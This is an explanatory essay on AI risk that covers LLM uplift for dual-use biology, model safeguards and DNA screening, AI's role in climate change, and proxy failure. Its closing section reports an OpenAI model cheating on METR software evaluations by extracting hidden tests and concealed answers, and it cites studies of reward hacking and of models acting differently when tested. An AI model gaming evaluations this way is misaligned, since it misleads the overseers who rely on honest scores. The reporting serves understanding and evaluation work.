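The effect looks large when the whole task happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have.

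### The laboratory trial

Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples sterile or recognising unhealthy cells. Biologists call these skills tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of whether AI can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site.

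From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless substitute virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

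Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

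The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But it may understate the danger in other ways, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate for the best models, especially once developers connect them to specialised tools.

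The models have also improved. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. The others often failed to do so because a model had given them bad advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded in the lab.

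That figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because the people who planned correctly may also have been the most careful workers. It still changes how to interpret the trial, since some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was an error by the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also SecureBio scientists, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The cell-culture result partly supports this, because more than half of the novices succeeded at that task even without AI. Measuring how much the better advice helps would require repeating the trial with current models.

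### What companies report about newer models

Anthropic judged in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the second judgement and objects that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten human experts. Neither judgement comes from a trial as large as Active Site's.

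OpenAI has started to test whether its models can run the laboratory work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. If robots could do the handling, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. However, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found last winter that laboratory robots were not widespread and usually needed a human operator nearby.

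The trials also leave out the people who may gain most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university biology could benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. The known cases of worrying use also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases, made public by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such research can also have an innocent purpose, so these cases don't establish that anybody was building a weapon. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

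### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

To estimate risk from uplift, a forecaster also needs to know how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many would try, and how often they would fail for other reasons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities. The experts' median answers were as follows.

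| Assumption | Risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the annual risk stayed constant, 0.3% would amount to about 3% over ten years and 1.5% to about 14%. Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their best models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and prevent "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The law would also require companies that make DNA to check their orders and customers.

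Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' answers aren't very consistent, so they are weak grounds for concluding that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI passed a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, even though the second would be much more alarming.

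*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by the institute (Parry, Williams and colleagues), reports forecasts that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists made before the Active Site results came out. AI had passed the virology test by then, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

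These forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median forecast fell to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They predicted that only 7% would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial. That may be too low, because forecasters have often underestimated the models' progress on tests.

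GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how AI could change the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year. Dividing the additional deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

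That event would fall far below the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so these forecasts can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures. The forecasts mostly concern epidemics that are much more likely and much less severe than a global catastrophe.

### Layers of defence

To cause a pandemic, an attacker has to get the necessary knowledge, turn a design into physical material, and release something that spreads before anyone can stop it. Defences exist at each stage, and they differ in which other threats they protect against.

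| Defence | Attack with AI's help | Attack without AI | Natural outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Yes | No | No |
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disease surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out such requests, and removing pathogen data from the training material. They work only where a developer applies them and keeps control of the model. Anybody can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 61.5% of the high-performing tools with the most potential for misuse were fully open source. Safeguards can also fail when a company controls its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran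 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

Strict filters also obstruct legitimate scientists, including those who work on pandemics. Anthropic's older safeguards were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Its newer ones restrict a wide range of dual-use research, according to the news station WDBO. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, where a vaccine researcher may well need the most help.

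DNA screening applies whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. Most designs are harmless until a company or a machine turns them into DNA. But screeners have largely relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can produce unfamiliar sequences that do the same thing. Gounder also describes gaps in the American rules on screening. The Belfer Center at Harvard has published proposals to require screening by every supplier, along with customer checks and a central system to detect split orders.

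The two measures that brought the experts' forecast down to 0.4% do nothing against a virus that jumps from animals to people. Surveillance, vaccines, better ventilation and drugs that work against many viruses at once do help against such a virus. Bengio and colleagues think these defences can probably reduce biological risks at least partly, whether or not AI is involved. People who disagree completely about AI can therefore agree to pay for them, and the historical rate of great natural plagues would by itself justify a lot of spending. However, they can't fully replace the first two measures, because they start to work only once a pathogen is spreading, and an attacker could choose one that existing vaccines don't cover.

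### AI's benefits for vaccines and drugs

AI also strengthens the last of these defences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues describe more recent results. AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind tool, designed proteins that attach to chosen targets between 3 and 300 times more strongly than earlier designs, which is useful in a drug. Another family of models designed small proteins to kill microbes, and 97% of those tested showed some activity.

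It is hard to say whether the benefits outweigh the added risk. Once designed, a vaccine still needs clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it. An attacker needs none of these, so faster design may help attackers sooner. But vaccine developers can use AI openly, with a full laboratory and expert colleagues, and today's systems seem to work best in those conditions. Natural diseases also kill people every year, while no epidemic from an AI-assisted attack is on record. Holding back medical AI to prevent such an attack would do continuing harm by slowing progress against those diseases.

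AI companies have tried to reduce this conflict by giving different users different access. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and offers the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.1, to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-science model with a similar system of "trust-based access", and includes tests of both useful and dangerous abilities. Vetting should protect better against strangers than against insiders, who already have permission.

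### What AI policy borrowed from biosafety

Biologists distinguish biosafety, which prevents accidents, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and the precautions increase with the danger of the organism. Level 1 requires only ordinary good practice, while staff at level 4 work in sealed suits or sealed cabinets. The Active Site volunteers worked at level 2.

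Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company must add stronger protections before it releases a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied Level 3 protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have their own graded frameworks, also added safeguards to models that year.

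Graded safety levels are attractive because a company commits to a response before it knows which model will need it. But a biosafety committee usually starts with an organism whose effects scientists have studied, whereas an AI company has to discover what its model can do, and its tests may miss something. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues note, and, unlike viruses, may behave differently as a result.

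Containment also differs, because a laboratory can study a pathogen for decades without letting it out, whereas a company makes money from a model by letting millions of people use it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. An escaped pathogen may also be impossible to recall, but laboratories don't release pathogens on purpose as part of their business. The two fields also differ in who sets the rules. Public health agencies publish the biosafety levels and do not profit from the experiments, while AI companies mostly wrote their own safety levels and judge for themselves when a model has reached one.

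AI researchers have also inherited an older argument over "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new abilities. The disputed ones make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Supporters say this work can warn of pathogens that might arise naturally. Opponents say the knowledge is rarely worth the risk of an accident or of showing someone how to make a dangerous pathogen. The United States paused federal funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and Gounder finds that its rules still have gaps.

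AI safety researchers do something comparable to gain-of-function research when they train a model to pursue a hidden objective in order to learn how to detect one, or remove a model's safeguards to measure the worst it could do. The case for this work is stronger than for most gain-of-function research, as long as the model is no more capable than those already in use, because its escape would then add little danger. The work resembles gain-of-function research more closely when it creates an ability that no available system has. Biological tests of AI pose a more direct risk, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen would itself be dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues report that developers sometimes withhold such results altogether, which protects the public but also prevents outsiders from checking the companies' conclusions.

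## How are AI risk and climate change connected?

AI is less closely linked to climate change than to pandemics, because nobody has described a short path from an AI model to a climate catastrophe. AI needs electricity, and generating it from fossil fuels adds to warming. AI can also help engineers cut emissions and help towns prepare for floods and heat. People who want rules for AI also look for lessons in the climate negotiations that governments have held since the early 1990s.

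### AI's own emissions

The most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about one and a half times as much as the United Kingdom. That was 17% more than in 2024, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. At the time, the agency expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its November outlook put the figure at roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

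Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the agency's global totals as 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 33,600 in 2030. Data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and would use about 3% in 2030, accounting for nearly a tenth of the growth.

The emissions depend on how power companies generate that electricity. The table below assumes that a kilowatt-hour from coal releases 950 grams of carbon dioxide and one from gas 450 grams, and that nuclear and renewable plants release none while running.

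| Assumed power mix | Grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | CO₂ from 1,000 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% nuclear and renewables, 20% gas | 90 | 90 million tonnes |
| 50% nuclear and renewables, 30% coal, 20% gas | 375 | 375 million tonnes |
| All gas | 450 | 450 million tonnes |
| 30% nuclear and renewables, 60% coal, 10% gas | 615 | 615 million tonnes |

The second row resembles the electricity mix that the IEA expects for the world in 2030. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* puts nuclear and renewables at about half of that mix, with coal still the largest single source.

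The agency's projection is somewhat lower than that row. In the spring it expected data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. In November it expected a 70% rise by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If both projections start from the same base, the 2030 figure is about 300 million tonnes, or 0.8% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes that the world's energy use now releases each year. The table's estimates range from about 0.2% to 1.6%.

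These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that handle email and bank payments, so they overstate the part due to AI. They also leave out the emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* warns of substantial uncertainty even about how much electricity data centres use today.

Gas could push the total well above the IEA's projection. The environmental writer Bill McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, quotes a September forecast that data centres' gas use will grow by 15 billion cubic feet a day in the decade to 2035. Burning that much gas would release around 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, before counting methane leaks. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast, in which emissions from all data centres and all fuels rise by only about 175 million tonnes over a similar period.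 The gas forecast also warrants some caution because it is more than double one made the previous December.

Even on the higher forecast, AI would be a small source of emissions compared with cars, steel or heating. The IEA still expects emissions from the power sector to fall this decade. But if a data centre uses the electricity from a new wind farm, that electricity cannot replace power from an old coal plant, so AI's growth slows the fall.

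### AI as a tool for climate work

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This saving is about three and a half times the electricity that data centres would use in 2030. Grid operators can use AI to predict when a transformer will fail and to send more power through existing lines, and factories can use it to waste less heat. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the agency estimated that AI could cut energy-related emissions by around 5% in 2035.

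Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut annual emissions from power, road vehicles, and meat and dairy by a combined 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. Almost all of the gap between the two figures comes from meat and dairy, where the saving depends on how readily people switch to substitutes that AI helps to develop.

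These are all estimates of what is possible, and adoption has been slow. In the IEA's survey of energy companies, the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Data centres produce emissions as soon as they open, but the savings depend on utilities hiring people who can use the software. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between data centre construction and the reforms needed to make use of the data centres.

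Savings can also shrink through the rebound effect, in which a cheaper service leads people to use more of it. Suppose AI route planning cuts a delivery firm's fuel use per kilometre by 10%. If lower prices then bring in enough orders to raise the distance driven by 6%, the firm's total fuel use falls by only 4.6%. If the distance rises by a little over 11%, the saving disappears.

AI has quickly become more efficient, but its electricity use has not fallen. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating videos, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. Lower costs presumably encouraged some of this use,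 though nobody has measured how much would have happened anyway.

For the whole economy, the closest published figure is the IEA's estimate that faster growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. This is broader than the rebound effect because it counts all the extra income that people would spend. Subtracting a full 3% saving gives a net change in energy use between a 2% fall and a 1% rise. This calculation is rough because the two estimates measure slightly different totals, but it does not support the claim that AI will automatically offset its own energy use. The IEA found that energy policy and energy technology affect total demand far more than AI's effect on growth does. A carbon price, for instance, would discourage the use of high-carbon electricity in both data centres and steelworks.

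The case for AI is easier to make in adaptation, where the benefit doesn't depend on total energy use. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model daily alongside its physics-based one. It reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and about a thousandfold reduction in the energy used per forecast. Such models learn from past weather, so they may perform worse if the changing climate produces storms unlike any on record. Better forecasts also save lives only if people receive the warning and have somewhere to go.

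### Climate policy as a precedent

Comparisons between AI and climate change became common in autumn 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI was getting out of control. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported slowing down. By October AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation" (The Star, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI*, 2026).

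In *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, the newsletter writer Jack Hopkins (2026) calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge. Scientists know how emissions warm the planet, and engineers know how to cut a power grid's emissions. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

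Climate change and AI risk both pose technical and political problems. Nobody yet has a cheap way to make all the world's cement or fly its airliners without emissions. One remedy for dangerous AI needs no breakthrough in alignment: not building it until somebody knows how to do so safely. Governments would still have to check that companies and rival countries complied, which depends on political will as much as on knowledge, and climate negotiators face the same problem.

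Speed is a better reason to treat the problems differently. Hopkins points out that climate change cannot end civilisation in 2027, whereas Amodei has warned that swarms of AI systems might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time governments have the evidence they want. Climate institutions are too slow to be a good model for responding to AI. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the next reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

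The urgency of a risk depends on when the chance to prevent the damage runs out, which may be long before the damage arrives. Hopkins concludes that AI should have people's attention now because it is the nearer danger, but delay is harmful for both problems. A coal plant that opens this year may run for forty years, and much of its carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries.

The problems also differ in how many people have to agree. Hopkins contrasts the eight billion people who use energy with the few thousand, in roughly five companies, who build the most advanced AI. The UN panel's figures partly support him, since the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, may be a closer precedent than the Paris climate agreement,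 because a small number of firms made most of those chemicals. However, those firms could sell substitutes, and no AI company has a substitute for more capable AI. The number of developers may also grow as the cost of training AI to a given level of ability falls.

Reversibility is harder to compare. The IPCC's most recent assessment found that warming would roughly stop once net emissions reached zero, contrary to Hopkins's claim that carbon dioxide already in the air commits the world to decades of further warming. But the warming would not reverse for centuries, and the seas would keep rising. An AI system can be much easier to undo, because a company can switch it off or withdraw it, unless people have already downloaded its weights or the system can prevent its own shutdown. Regulators can therefore correct most mistakes with AI easily up to a certain point and perhaps not at all afterwards,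 whereas climate change worsens gradually.

#### Who gains from delay, and who gains from alarm

AI executives have warned of the harm from their product and called for a slowdown, while oil companies spent decades playing down the harm from theirs. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) writes that nothing like the executives' call has happened in forty years of climate politics. He thinks it deserves to be taken seriously, although he still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat".

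In *Is AI digital coal?*, the climate futurist Alex Steffen (2026) sees AI risk and climate change as similar in that both escalate out of sight and meet with political denial. But he thinks the comparison fails where some AI insiders talk up the worst cases to raise the value of their expertise or shares, since it is hard to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) answers that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker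 evidence about the remedies they propose, since a company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most.

AI executives are in a similar position to governments in climate talks. Each company would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so each asks for a limit that binds everybody, just as a country hesitates to cut emissions while its competitors burn coal. In both cases, public statements of concern are easy to make, so they show less commitment than accepting a limit that somebody else can enforce.

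Drawing on China's shift on climate policy, Kyle Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese officials will take large-scale AI risks seriously when they see them as a domestic problem, and that they need not believe in imminent superintelligence to do so. Chan describes how Chinese leaders long resisted binding climate commitments, while some commentators called low-carbon policy a Western plot to hold the country back. A four-year study by twelve government agencies, published in 2006, found that warming already threatened China's own food supply and ecosystems. In 2011, clean technology became a core part of the national five-year plan.

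The advice seems sound, but the precedent is less encouraging than it looks. Clean energy also gave China cleaner air, less dependence on imported oil and a huge export industry, while AI safety rules offer few such benefits. The change also took more than twenty years, counting from 1988, when China helped to found the IPCC.

The Swiss commentator Patrick Toggweiler (2026) argues in *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen* that scientists have warned about the climate for 75 years and that people should not repeat the mistake of ignoring such warnings with AI. The climate record shows that waiting for complete certainty does harm, but it can't establish that the warnings about AI are true, because climate scientists were right for reasons of physics that have no counterpart in AI.

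### *Climate Endgame* and the study of worst cases

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, and ten colleagues argued that climate research had neglected worst-case scenarios. They cited counts of how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming, which suggested that warming of 3°C or more received little attention relative to its likelihood. They attributed this neglect to the focus on the Paris targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a habit of seeking consensus, and scientists' fear of seeming alarmist.

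Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to find out whether climate change could end civilisation through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and how one failure might set off others. They did not claim that it probably would. For example, about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a high-emissions scenario, about 2 billion would by 2070, and the affected areas would include two nuclear-armed states and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. A study of average losses in each sector would miss this overlap of heat, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Kemp and colleagues proposed an "integrated catastrophe assessment" to look for such links, and a special IPCC report on the subject.

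Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already relied too heavily on extreme scenarios. The best known is RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had pointed out in 2020 that it generally required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100. Many studies nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", so readers could easily mistake an unlikely future for the expected one. The estimate of 2 billion people has a similar weakness because it assumes both high emissions and rapid population growth.

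Both sides can be right, because studying extreme emissions is different from studying extreme outcomes. A researcher who runs a crop model under RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, doesn't learn whether a bad harvest would lead to war. Moderate emissions could also lead to disaster if the climate proves more sensitive than expected or a fragile state has a run of bad luck. The field had many studies of high emissions but very little research on how climate change might lead to outcomes such as war.

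Some climate scientists also object that talk of doom persuades people that action is pointless, as Michael Mann has long warned. Kemp and colleagues answered that research in the 1980s on nuclear winter, which showed how a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet, added to the pressure for disarmament. This is only one example, and the effect of such warnings probably depends on whether people hear about a remedy along with the danger.

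AI safety has almost the opposite imbalance. It began with the worst case and has only recently acquired much data on ordinary failures. Its researchers could copy the climate scientists' practice of running many models on the same published scenarios, which lets outsiders see whether two results differ because of the evidence or the assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress are a start. AI safety researchers should also retire scenarios that events have made implausible, which climate scientists learned to do late. Climate researchers could more often start from a disaster and work backwards to the steps that would have to happen first, as AI safety researchers routinely do.

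In both fields, estimates can lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic scientist wrote that he "personally" put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hopkins, who attributes the estimate to Hubinger, changed the timeframe to "this decade", which many readers would take to end in 2030. Prideaux (2026) recounts in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE* that by October, people at a community gathering were sharing a meme that presented the 10% as a fact. The climate scenario RCP8.5 became "business as usual" in much the same way, as people repeated the result without the assumptions.

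## Do algorithmic bias and loss of control over AI share causes?

Algorithmic bias does less damage than a pandemic or severe warming would, but it has more in common technically with loss of control over AI. Both can begin when a computer system does well on the wrong measure. Developers often have no data on what they care about, such as a patient's health or the quality of a program, so they train and judge the system on a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with the goal. Proxy failure occurs when the system does well on the proxy and badly on the goal.

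### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use software to choose who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

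Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with the later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

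At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

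The bias arose because the software predicted medical costs and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Sick people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

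The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The software did what its makers had specified, and predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

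| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the model predicted illness instead of cost, the patients it selected accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, and the share who were Black nearly doubled. The software's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers had the model predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from existing records, so it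 does not establish how many patients later received better care.

Later research has found that extra data can make this kind of bias worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who later had at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients for enrolment.

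Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the result with an example from policing. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where fewer offences are enough to build up that record. Living there correctly predicts more future arrests. But if the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person who lives there probably commits fewer offences than the other. They conclude that developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is positively related to the proxy (here, arrests) and negatively related to the goal (here, offending), or the reverse.

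A better proxy can still be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses also depend on clinicians' judgement and on access to care. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded conditions, so counting conditions may understate need in the same group as using cost does. If so, the original study underestimated the bias.

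### An AI agent that looked for the answers

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without doing the intended task. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model sometimes tried to get the answers instead of solving the task. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

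The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A buyer who saw only the raw score would have thought the model's time horizon was over twenty times as long as its permitted solutions support.

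Training can produce this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever led to high scores, including shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which had gone through much more of this training. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, that model exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one model family. Task-specific training may not be necessary, because *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models also scored well on visible measures while neglecting hidden safety goals on tasks they had not been trained on.

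### The common mathematics

The score is U = V + e, where V is the true value and e is the error. In the hospital, V is a patient's need for care. In METR's evaluation, V is how well the model did the intended task.

Suppose that V and e are independent, average zero and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The variance of a quantity, written var, measures how widely it spreads around its average. The expected true value for a given score is then:

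E[V | U] = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

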